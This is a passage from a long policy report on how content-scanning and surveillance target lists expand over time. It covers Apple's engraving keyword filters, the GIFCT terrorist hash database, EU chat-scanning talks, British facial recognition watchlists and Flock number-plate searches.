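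Apple appears to have made its Hong Kong and Taiwan lists by removing entries from the mainland China list. Every Chinese-language rule in Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong also applied on the mainland. Some rules in Hong Kong and Taiwan contained simplified Chinese characters that customers there could not have engraved anyway, so Apple would have had no reason to write those rules for them. Of the five kinds of change, this is closest to scanning more people, since Apple applied words chosen for one population to two others.

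Part of the mainland list seems to have come from elsewhere, since long runs of its entries matched lists from a Chinese live-streaming service and a mobile game. If each entry had a one-in-six chance of matching by coincidence, the probability of 50 matches in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁹. The borrowed entries included insults aimed at the game's customer service staff, a fan site that had been offline since 2005, and ten people surnamed Zhang, most of whom had no clear political significance.

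Apple replied that it had compiled its rules largely by hand and that no government or third party had been involved. The evidence of copying makes the first claim hard to accept, and a company that copies a list may also adopt its purposes without knowing them. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) found no political censorship in another Apple list, the profanity filter for the voice assistant Siri.

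The follow-up also found that publicity had led Apple to remove 31 rules in Taiwan by February 2022, nearly all of them political. In Hong Kong it had removed only two, the word for "feces" and a single character meaning "central", probably because they were too broad. Hong Kong's national security law allows police to order deletions, but Citizen Lab found nothing in it that required companies to filter keywords in advance. The researchers thought it plausible that Apple was trying to please the Chinese government. They asked Apple to explain and had received no answer when they published.

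### Blocking laws that never took effect

Germany passed a law in June 2009 that would have made internet providers block a secret list of child abuse sites compiled by the federal police. More than 134,000 people signed a petition against it. Opponents argued that police should get the pages deleted at their source, and that a secret blocking system could easily be extended to other subjects.

The Free Democrats, who opposed blocking, joined the government after an election that autumn. The law came into force in February 2010, but the government told the police not to compile the list, and parliament repealed the law in December 2011. These decisions stopped expansion before it could start, because providers never had to build the equipment for the first list. They also gave up whatever protection the blocks would have provided.

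After the repeal, German internet providers and copyright owners set up their own scheme in 2021 to block piracy sites, without a new blocking law.

Britain also abandoned a blocking power before using it. The Digital Economy Act 2010 allowed ministers to create a procedure for blocking sites that infringed copyright. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reviewed the plan and concluded that the procedure would not be an effective way to decide which sites to block. On 3 August 2011 the government announced that it would not bring the power into force.

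That was six days after the Newzbin2 ruling. The studios had obtained their block under an older copyright law, and later court orders adopted most of the features Ofcom had recommended for a blocking scheme.

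## What happened to shared hash databases

Most website blocklists serve one country or one company, but a single hash database can supply companies around the world. The oldest databases have stayed limited to child sexual abuse material. In 2016, however, engineers and campaigners extended hash matching to terrorist material, and the companies that built the database for it have widened the rules for what it includes more than once.

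### PhotoDNA's narrow start

Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). NCMEC had reviewed almost 30 million abuse photographs and videos since 2003, but companies using PhotoDNA were at first to look for only a small part of them, the "worst" images. These showed penetrative abuse of children confirmed to be prepubescent, so there could be little disagreement about whether an image belonged on the list. Later lists covered more, and the Internet Watch Foundation's now includes realistic AI-generated images, but the subject is still child sexual abuse.

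Microsoft also offers PhotoDNA as an online service, which it "currently exclusively" uses to find images of child exploitation, according to its *PhotoDNA FAQ*. An outside company vets applicants, and customers agree to let Microsoft monitor and audit their use. These limits are contractual, and the software itself works with any picture. Microsoft even supplies a test database of harmless images so that customers can practise responding to a match.

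### The move to terrorist material

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who had helped develop PhotoDNA, became an adviser to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit led by former American officials. In June 2016 the project announced a similar tool for extremist images, video and audio. It also proposed a National Office for Reporting Extremism, which would keep a database of extremist content for technology companies to use.

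Facebook, Twitter and other companies were reluctant, arguing that extremist content had more grey areas than child abuse images, the University of Rochester reported. Fortune (2016) described a call that April on which companies were wary of letting an outside group define what was unacceptable. A film of a killing has the same hash whether an account posts it as propaganda, as news or as evidence of a war crime.

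In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a database of their own. It would hold hashes of the "most extreme and egregious" terrorist images and videos that the companies had already removed, according to Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*. Each company would apply its own rules to matches and choose what to contribute, so the companies using the database would also decide what went into it. Farid wanted a third party to define extremist content instead, and told reporters that "complete transparency" was needed about how material entered the database, according to The World (2017).

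In 2017 the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database. Most of the database's image hashes use PDQ, but GIFCT (2021) notes that it also supports PhotoDNA. An algorithm written to find child abuse images can therefore also match images against this second list.

### How GIFCT widened its rules

| Date | What members could add |
|---|---|
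| 2017 | Images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list |
| 2019 | Footage by attackers who filmed or live-streamed their violence |
| 2022 | Attackers' manifestos, branded extremist publications and web addresses |

GIFCT says it began with the UN list because its members had no agreed definition of terrorism. Nearly all the hashes came from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other groups the UN had designated.

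The database's original scope is less clear than the table suggests. The 2016 announcement did not mention the UN, and outsiders learned of the restriction to a UN list from a 2019 transparency report. GIFCT's 2021 review refers to the Security Council's consolidated list, which covers all UN sanctions, but its latest annual reports refer only to the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. How far the database has moved from its original scope depends on which description is right.

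The first expansion followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. The gunman live-streamed it, but he did not belong to a group on the UN list. GIFCT created a separate label for his footage and then a general procedure, which members could use when four conditions were met:

- there had been a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence attack;
- somebody had recorded or live-streamed it;
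- the footage showed murder or attempted murder;
- it was spreading on members' platforms, or seemed certain to.

This expanded the category, because the rule now depends on what a video shows rather than who produced it. "Mass violence" does not require a political motive, and members have since used the procedure for shootings at a bank in Kentucky and a high school in Iowa. The database no longer holds only terrorist material in the usual sense, though few people would object to blocking a murderer's own film of the murder.

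GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy v1.0* (December 2022) opened the database to content from movements that are not on any UN list. This content must pass four tests: the producer is not a government body; there is a logo, slogan or other sign of affiliation; hatred of a protected group is central to the movement; and the content itself calls for violence. It must also be an attacker's manifesto, a branded publication, or a web address flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that alerts companies to terrorist material.

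These tests are stricter than the general word "extremist" would be. An angry pamphlet that does not call for violence would fail them, and so would a film in which a national army celebrates killing civilians. Web addresses add a new difficulty because the page at a listed address can change after somebody has checked it, whereas an image hash always refers to the same picture.

### What the database contains

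At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, roughly 123,500 more than a year earlier, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. GIFCT had 39 members. Seven joined during the year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, and X, formerly Twitter, left. Members do not necessarily use the hashes. The report lists 23 platforms and companies that use the database or are connecting to it, and the list does not include Anthropic.

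The hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT gave the same total for the end of 2024. Most of the hashes added in 2025 were therefore probably of altered copies of material already in the database, unless members removed about as many items as they added.

GIFCT also labels entries by the behaviour they show. The figures for earlier years come from GIFCT's 2021 review and a 2019 report that Just Security examined in *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's 'Transparency Report' Raises More Questions*.

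| Label | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 85.5% | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 4.8% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 9.1% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Footage from particular attacks | 0.6% | 6.7% | about 13%, counted separately |

The first four figures for 2025 are percentages of the hashes that have a behavioural label, which make up 92% of the database, so glorification accounts for about 70% of the whole database. Some hashes also have a label for a particular attack.

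The number of hashes is a poor guide to the range of subjects in the database. A video of one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database, while footage of the bank shooting in Kentucky accounts for three.

The 2019 expansion has had a much larger effect than the 2022 expansion. Manifestos were a major reason for changing the rules, but the database contains only about 200 texts. Some pages of manifestos may be among the images. The 2025 totals do not include web addresses, and GIFCT plans to discuss how members should share them in 2026, so that part of the expansion may have had little effect so far.

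### Why critics wanted a broader list

Some of the pressure to expand came from people worried about human rights. GIFCT had commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which found that many of the people it consulted thought the narrow list reflected a bias in counterterrorism. The database concentrated on Islamist groups and largely missed white supremacists.

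The omission also made the database less useful. Members could share hashes of the Christchurch gunman's video but not of his manifesto. A few months later, the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited the manifesto as an inspiration. Neither gunman belonged to a group on the UN list, and the database did not accept PDF documents.

GIFCT interviewed every member in February 2021 and invited outside proposals. In July it published the papers it had commissioned, together with its plan to add three new categories. The plan expanded the list again, although it aimed to correct a bias. This expansion is hard to call creep in Koops's sense, because GIFCT treated the change as significant and argued for it publicly. The people whose posts the members scan had no vote on it.

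It is unclear whether the expansion reduced the bias. GIFCT's reports divide the database by behaviour and by attack, not by group or ideology, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns the far right. Just Security had asked for a breakdown by organisation in 2019. Adding neo-Nazi magazines would also not help a Muslim user whose news report somebody had wrongly hashed as propaganda, because that user needs the company to remove the entry.

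GIFCT has tended to look for gaps in its database more than for material that should not be there. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a 2024 panel asked to review the criteria and "put forward suggestions for expansion". But the resulting recommendations, written with terrorism researchers at the START consortium, concerned transparency and accuracy, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The number of hashes fell slightly in 2024 after members reviewed their submissions.

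### Secrecy, mistakes and outside audit

In 2019, Just Security complained mainly that outsiders knew almost nothing about what the database contained, how often companies wrongly flagged posts, or how often users appealed. It objected especially to the glorification label, which covers content that "glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates" an attack. Those words could include sympathy for a political cause or a news report. The label least likely to cause dispute, imminent threats, made up less than half a percent of the database.

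Evidence already showed that automated removal could go wrong. After the Christchurch attack, YouTube suspended human review to remove copies of the video faster, and acknowledged that it had also taken down news reports. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos. Neither case shows that a shared hash was at fault, but a wrong entry in a shared database could cause similar removals on every member platform that acted on it without checking the content.

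GIFCT replies that a match does not remove anything, because each member reviews the content under its own policies. That review is a safeguard at a company with enough moderators. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), an account of a discussion among companies and rights groups, warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to check content that a shared hash flags.

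Members can also record whether they agree with an entry. About 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2025, nearly all of it favourable. The feedback is mildly reassuring about those entries, but they may not be typical of the rest.

An outside audit would be difficult in practice because GIFCT holds hashes but not the original files, and members delete their own copies when their retention periods end. Some members then withdraw the hash, but they do not have to. If the hash remains, an auditor cannot look up what it represents and may have to wait for a matching file to appear. Just Security proposed a continuing third-party audit of errors, and also proposed giving accredited researchers access to the content itself. That access would require somebody to keep the files.

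Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion saw a further risk of "scope creep" as companies move from sharing hashes to sharing usernames, web addresses and other "signals". Some banks have explored contributing signals about fraud or child exploitation. Unlike a hash, which identifies a file, a username identifies a person, so a mistake could affect that person on more than one service. One participant still thought that not using these databases probably posed larger risks to human rights.

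### Databases that have kept their subject

The child abuse hash lists of NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation still cover only the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, as does Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. Hash matching has since spread to other kinds of content.

StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta's support in 2021, has also kept to its original purpose. It helps adults whose intimate pictures others have shared, or threatened to share, without consent. The person computes the hash on their own phone or computer and submits only the hash, so StopNCII never receives the picture. This protects the victim, but StopNCII cannot check whether an entry is an intimate image, so the companies that use its list have to check when they find a match.

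These lists have firmer boundaries than GIFCT's. Criminal law defines child sexual abuse images fairly precisely, and the person in an intimate picture can usually say whether they agreed to its publication. GIFCT's members had to borrow a definition of terrorism and then replace it when it proved too narrow.

### Europe's rules on scanning messages

Governments have begun passing and proposing laws that require companies to do hash matching, which had been voluntary, or that determine when they may do it.

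| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU temporary rules on child abuse scanning | In force until 3 April 2028 |
| EU permanent regulation on child sexual abuse | Under negotiation |
| Ofcom's code on hash matching for child abuse images | In force since March 2025 |
| Ofcom's measures on terrorism and intimate images | Proposed in June 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Signed in May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |

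European privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exception to scan them. The EU created a temporary one in 2021, and Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* cites it as the basis for using PhotoDNA in messaging services. The exception lapsed in April 2026. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that EU countries adopted a replacement in July that excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

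From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under these rules must publish figures on matches, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish blog that campaigns against the scanning. The figures should show how often the systems make mistakes, but would not necessarily reveal a new category of target.

The permanent regulation has been under discussion since the European Commission proposed it in May 2022. The Commission wanted to include encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that both the European Parliament and the member states rejected that. The proposal is therefore narrower in this important respect, at least for now.

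The remaining dispute concerns what companies may look for and whose messages they may check. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, and wants them to target specific users with a judge's approval.

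Hash lists cover only known images, so permission to search for new images and grooming would extend scanning from matching against lists to using models that judge unfamiliar content. Parliament's position would restrict both what services search for and whom they scan. Meister (2026) explains in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the choice is partly between allowing services to scan everybody and requiring them to scan suspects, so Parliament's position could also demand more of companies.

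One reason to support broad scanning is that a list of known images cannot protect a child whose abuse has just been filmed. Spain's representative said that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

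Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats. Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, then considered approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, bypassing Parliament's negotiators, but denied having contacted the leaders. On 2 December, Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) described important points as still open before the next talks on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary rules continue.

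### What Europol asked for

The 2022 proposal would also create an EU centre to maintain databases of abuse material and check companies' reports before passing them to the police. Europol, the EU's police agency, discussed this with Commission officials in July 2022. Balkan Insight, a news site that obtained the minutes, reported in September 2023 that Europol had made two requests.

Europol wanted access to all the data, without filtering by the centre, because even an innocent picture might one day help an investigation. Unfiltered access would remove the step meant to keep false matches away from the police. Europol also suggested extending the proposal to detection in other areas of crime. A Commission official expressed understanding but urged realism, given how sensitive the plan already was.

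The minutes are good evidence that Europol, a likely user of the system, wanted it to cover more categories before it existed, but they do not show that Europol got this. The regulation under negotiation is still about child sexual abuse, and the official's reply suggests that public opposition had some effect.

The EU also does not require companies to scan for terrorist material. The Commission's 2018 proposal on terrorist content encouraged automated tools, but the regulation adopted in 2021 does not let authorities force a company to use them, though they can order it to remove particular content within an hour.

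### British and American duties

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Under its first codes of practice, in force since March 2025, certain services should compare images with hashes of known child abuse material. This applies to content that users share publicly, not to private messages. A company can use another method if it shows that the method meets the duty in the Act.

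In June 2025 Ofcom proposed hash matching for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent. A company already scanning for child abuse would then run more lists on much the same equipment, as BT did when the High Court ordered it to use Cleanfeed against piracy. Unlike BT's customers, the public could comment on the proposal before any company had to act on it. GIFCT would be an obvious source of terrorist hashes, although only its members can use them. If the measure led companies to rely on GIFCT's list, criteria written for a voluntary scheme would help determine how they met a legal duty.

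The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act does not mention hashes, but hashing the image is the easiest way to find the copies.

Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worry about false requests, because 48 hours leaves companies little time to check them and the Act protects companies that remove lawful content in good faith. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because of how people treated him online. An ordinary unflattering photograph falls outside the Act, but a company in a hurry might still remove it and add its hash to the list of images to block.

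## What happened to police watchlists for faces and number plates

Shared hash databases keep entries for years, but British police delete each face watchlist after the deployment. Outsiders can therefore mainly track changes in the rules about who may be listed.

### How police compile a watchlist

Officers choose a place, a time and a purpose, then select people for a watchlist from a much larger collection of photographs. Police took most of these photographs in custody, where they can photograph anyone they arrest, so the collection includes people who were never charged. The High Court ruled in 2012 that London's police were keeping such pictures unlawfully. Forces responded mainly by letting people apply for deletion.

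A senior officer, normally a superintendent, approves the deployment and the watchlist. At Immigration Enforcement, a Grade 7 (a middle-ranking civil servant) can approve them. Staff then load the photographs. They may add a "blue watchlist" of colleagues who walk past the cameras, to measure how often the system recognises people who are on a list.

After the deployment, the agency keeps a record of the location, the legal basis, the reasons for the list, its composition and the results. Outsiders can learn from this record how many people police were looking for and why, but they usually cannot check whether a particular person belonged on the list.

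### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed South Wales Police's cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The force's watchlists then held between 400 and 800 people. They could include suspects and people wanted on warrants, as well as missing people, people whose presence at an event caused concern, and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

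The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that this use of the cameras was unlawful. The force's policies gave individual officers "too much discretion" over who to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The intelligence category was a particular problem because it could cover anybody an officer wanted to know more about. The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on privacy or done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

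Police could respond to the ruling by writing clearer policies, because it did not require a new Act of Parliament and the judges did not think that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. South Wales Police revised its policies, and in 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance. The guidance lets forces list people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose bail or court order bars them from a place, missing people at risk, and people who might harm themselves or others. In some circumstances they can also list victims, witnesses and associates of a wanted person.

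These categories are clearer than those in the Bridges case but not much narrower. A force can follow the guidance and still look for people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

### London's longer lists

The Metropolitan Police first experimented with short watchlists. On Remembrance Sunday in 2017, the force looked for about 50 "fixated individuals", people known for obsessive behaviour towards public figures, although it did not want to arrest them. Its list at Oxford Circus had about 7,300 people in February 2020 and about 9,800 in January 2022. By 2025, lists of more than 15,000 people were common.

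Most of this growth may come from more entries of the same kind, since police in a city of nine million want to find many people. But officers can hardly have reason to expect each of 15,000 people to appear on one street. A list that long is closer to a list of everyone wanted across London than to a selection made for one deployment.

The force also looks for people who are free but must obey certain conditions. In January 2025, its cameras in south London picked out a registered sex offender walking with a six-year-old girl. A court order forbade him to be alone with young children, and he went to prison for two years. Police would probably have missed him if the list had contained only people wanted for arrest.

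At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, for breaching civil orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Whether putting them on a watchlist added a new category depends on the starting point. The 2022 guidance already allowed police to list some people under court orders, but anyone who thought the cameras were for finding wanted criminals would see this as a new category.

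### More cameras and more people

From October 2025 to March 2026, the force tried cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Staff watched the alerts remotely and sent officers to stop people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, the pilot led to 173 arrests, and the force planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

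Fixed cameras increase the number of people scanned, as did the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition at the "Unite the Kingdom" protest in May 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes this as the first use at a protest, though South Wales Police's cameras had scanned demonstrators at the arms fair in 2018. Even if the watchlist contained only violent suspects, everyone who attended had to accept a face scan, which may keep some people away from protests.

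### What the police gained

The number of people police scan for each arrest varies widely. Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns* reports that Sarah Jones, then the policing minister, credited facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police gives the same figure for its deployments, which scanned more than three million faces. Statewatch quotes figures for Essex, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) gives those for a £320,000 trial by London's rail police.

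| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | More than 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | About 3,300 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | About 19,000 |
| London rail trial | More than 500,000 | None directly | Not applicable |

Some people passed the cameras more than once, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. Even so, the Croydon arrests included people wanted for rape and kidnap, whom officers could have taken a long time to find by other means. The rail trial suggests that results depend heavily on the place and the list. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the total from Croydon alone.

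The Home Office says recorded crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the fall the cameras caused, because crime might have fallen anyway or moved to nearby streets. Comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would give better evidence.

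False alerts have been rare. The Metropolitan Police reported ten in the year to September 2025, though eight of the ten people were black. Officers compare the pictures before they stop anyone, but this does not catch every mistake. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, after the system mistook him for somebody else, and they asked for his fingerprints although he showed them identity documents. The check also does not protect people who should never have been on the list, because it can confirm only that a face matches the photograph.

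techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* cites a government survey in which two in three people supported police use of the technology, although many worried about misuse and false identification. That support may not extend to every use. Someone who wants police to find a rapist may object to them using the same camera to look for a witness or a visa overstayer.

### Immigration Enforcement widens its rules

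The clearest British case of a watchlist expanding to new categories took less than a year. Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, began with a second list on cameras, using staff supplied partly by the South Wales and Greater Manchester police forces, and then widened the list.

| Policy | Who could be listed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order | A time-limited trial at a port |
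| February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime | A specified port or ports |
| October 2026 | Also, potentially, people liable to immigration detention or who broke their conditions of entry or stay | Transport hubs, busy events and other places |

In its first policy, Immigration Enforcement wrote that the watchlist would "currently" consist of people under deportation orders, which left room to add others. The agency kept the word in the February version, which added people wanted on warrants. It ran three trials at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland, between November 2025 and February 2026. *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) cites official data showing three arrests in nine days.

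The October policy matters more because it covers breaches that officials handle administratively rather than as crimes. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reports that people who had overstayed a visa could be included, but describes this as a possible future use, not a confirmed deployment. A spokesperson said only that the Home Office was "considering further trials". If it goes ahead, cameras at transport hubs and events would also scan many more people, most of whom have no connection with immigration enforcement.

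Under the policy, no one under 18 may be listed and officers may not act on an automated alert alone, according to Carter (2026), in *Shabana Mahmood expands Uk Home Office Facial Recognition Immigration plan*. The Home Office argues that cameras would cause less disruption than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. That could be true for the families and colleagues of people it is looking for, but the cameras would scan everyone who passes through a station.

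Errors could also be more common on an immigration watchlist than on a list of people wanted by the courts. The3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, points to past errors in the Home Office's electronic visa records. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) quotes the group's demand that the department explain how it "identifies and corrects errors" before using the data to target people. Someone with a valid visa could be correctly identified and still be stopped by mistake because their record is wrong.

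The expansion was public but received little attention at first. The Home Office published the new policy on 8 October as guidance for officials. Five days later, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) presented it as a set of rules on watchlist safeguards, police cooperation and accuracy. On 30 October, Computer Weekly reported criticism of the move into civil enforcement, and the Guardian covered it on 4 November. Harkness writes that the relevant documents had disappeared from the government's website by 5 November. This fits Koops's definition of function creep quite well, because the change was visible but its significance was easy to miss.

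### Shop watchlists that alert the police

Private companies keep watchlists too. Facewatch, a British company, scans people entering shops such as Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar, and alerts staff when somebody on its list walks in. Shops report people they suspect of theft or violence, so a store employee can start the process of adding somebody to the list. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose, after Facewatch agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and serious offences.

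In July 2026, Facewatch announced that it would also alert the police when it recognised the most serious offenders. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reports that the alerts would take four seconds on average and that the company planned to launch them in the autumn. The same watchlist entry that once led a guard to watch a customer could now bring police officers to the shop.

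Restricting alerts to the "worst offenders" should keep the number down, and a shop worker facing someone with a record of violence has good reason to want help quickly. But the company decides who is in that group, based on what shops report. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave after her face matched a Facewatch entry. A shop had accused her of stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. The software had identified her correctly, so better face recognition would not have helped her.

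### The law announced in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the government promised a specific law on police face recognition. The Home Office says the law will require use of the technology to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police use it only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Harkness reports that the government will put the new framework in its Police Reform Bill.

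This wording mainly limits when and where police may use the cameras. It does not require everyone on the watchlist to be wanted. An officer who believed that one wanted robber might be at a station could meet the condition and then load a list that also included witnesses and people under court orders. A list of 15,000 people would also make the condition easy to meet, because at least one of them could be on almost any busy London street.

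The word "wanted" could restrict watchlists more if the law defined it and applied it to every entry. A strict definition would exclude missing people and most of the sex offenders stopped at Notting Hill. The government seems unlikely to want that, since it praised the Notting Hill operation in its announcement. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would cover "limited safeguarding uses" as well as law enforcement, so the bill may allow searches for vulnerable people.

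The details may come in a legal code of practice, which the government will write in consultation with a new independent watchdog. The watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise the police. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology, but it would have little basis for objecting to a new category if the code allowed it. Ministers could also find a code easier to revise than an Act, depending on how the bill provides for amendments. The EU's closed list of offences, by contrast, is part of the legislation.

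It is also unclear how far the new rules will restrict immigration officers. The announcement is about the police, but the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will cover "law enforcement and other public bodies", with specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use the technology. Immigration Enforcement could therefore come under the watchdog's oversight but also gain a firmer legal basis for its wider list. Shops will have a separate code.

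Parliament can still answer these questions. EconoTimes reports that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees the current rules, supports the plan but says lawmakers must define the safeguards. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including face recognition.

### Flock's hot lists and searches

American police have a similar system for cars. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies number plate cameras to thousands of police departments. Each camera photographs every passing vehicle and records its plate, the time, the place and features such as its colour or a roof rack. Flock normally keeps the records for 30 days.

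One way police can use number plate cameras is to check plates against a target list called a hot list. When a camera reads a plate on the list, the system alerts officers within seconds, and it keeps doing so until somebody removes the entry. Many entries come from the FBI's national database of stolen cars and wanted people, and a department can add its own.

In a one-off search of stored records, an officer enters a plate or a description of a car, gives a reason, and sees where the car has been. The search can cover one town or, where departments have agreed to share data, cameras across the country. It adds nothing to the hot list, so an auditor has to check the search log instead.

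Agencies outside a police department can change the hot lists it uses. In the early 2000s, federal officials began adding a new category, people with outstanding deportation orders, to the FBI database, which local police had used mainly to find criminals and stolen property. How this change affects cameras today depends on whether an entry includes a number plate and which parts of the database a department loads.

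### Immigration, abortion and protest searches

The best-known controversies over Flock concerned searches rather than hot lists. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media examined a search log from Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches by local and state police that were made for federal agencies or had a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Towns that had bought cameras to find stolen cars were helping, often without knowing it, to find people for deportation. The cameras were collecting the same records as before, but police were using them for a new purpose.

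That month, 404 Media also reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason that she "had an abortion". The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. That October, 404 Media and the Electronic Frontier Foundation published records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation into the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. Prosecutors told them they could not.

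The foundation then analysed 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, such as an assault at a demonstration, but the reasons given in the log are often too short to tell.

Other searches were plain abuse. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used the cameras more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. Search logs are better at exposing this kind of abuse than at stopping immigration searches, which the officers making them often considered part of their job.

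### How Flock and local governments responded

In June 2025, Flock said it would block outside agencies' searches of Illinois cameras if the searches mentioned immigration or abortion, because state law forbids sharing plate data for those purposes. It later made officers choose a reason from a menu of offences. These changes stop officers who state a forbidden purpose, but an officer can still choose another reason, and "investigation" had been a common entry in the logs.

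Flock had also been giving federal agencies access through pilot projects that many of its customers did not know about. It paused the projects in August 2025, after Illinois officials found that Customs and Border Protection had been able to search cameras in the state. The company then labelled federal users separately and removed them from its statewide and national search tools, so each department would have to choose whether to share data with them.

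Several cities decided this was not enough. Santa Cruz, California, voted to end its contract in January 2026. The police chief of nearby Mountain View turned off the city's cameras the following month, after an audit found that federal agencies had searched its data through a national setting the city had not authorised. The setting had changed how the data was used without any new list or camera.

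Ending a contract stops every use of the cameras, including those that residents support. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, police in Rhode Island used Flock's network to trace the suspect's car. Some states have tried to allow such uses while banning others. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 allows police to use number plate readers only for listed purposes, such as investigating crimes and finding missing people. Washington State passed restrictions in 2026, including a ban on using the data for immigration enforcement.

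## The argument that lists will expand, and the replies

Some target lists take on new kinds of target within months, while others have kept to one subject for more than fifteen years. Critics of client-side scanning argue that nobody should count on a list staying narrow. The best-known version of the argument comes from Abelson and colleagues, a group of fourteen security researchers who were responding to Apple's 2021 plan to check iPhone photographs for known abuse images. They make the case over several chapters, but its main steps are these:

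1. Once a matching engine is running on people's devices, adding a new kind of target costs almost nothing.
2. Somebody with power will want to add one.
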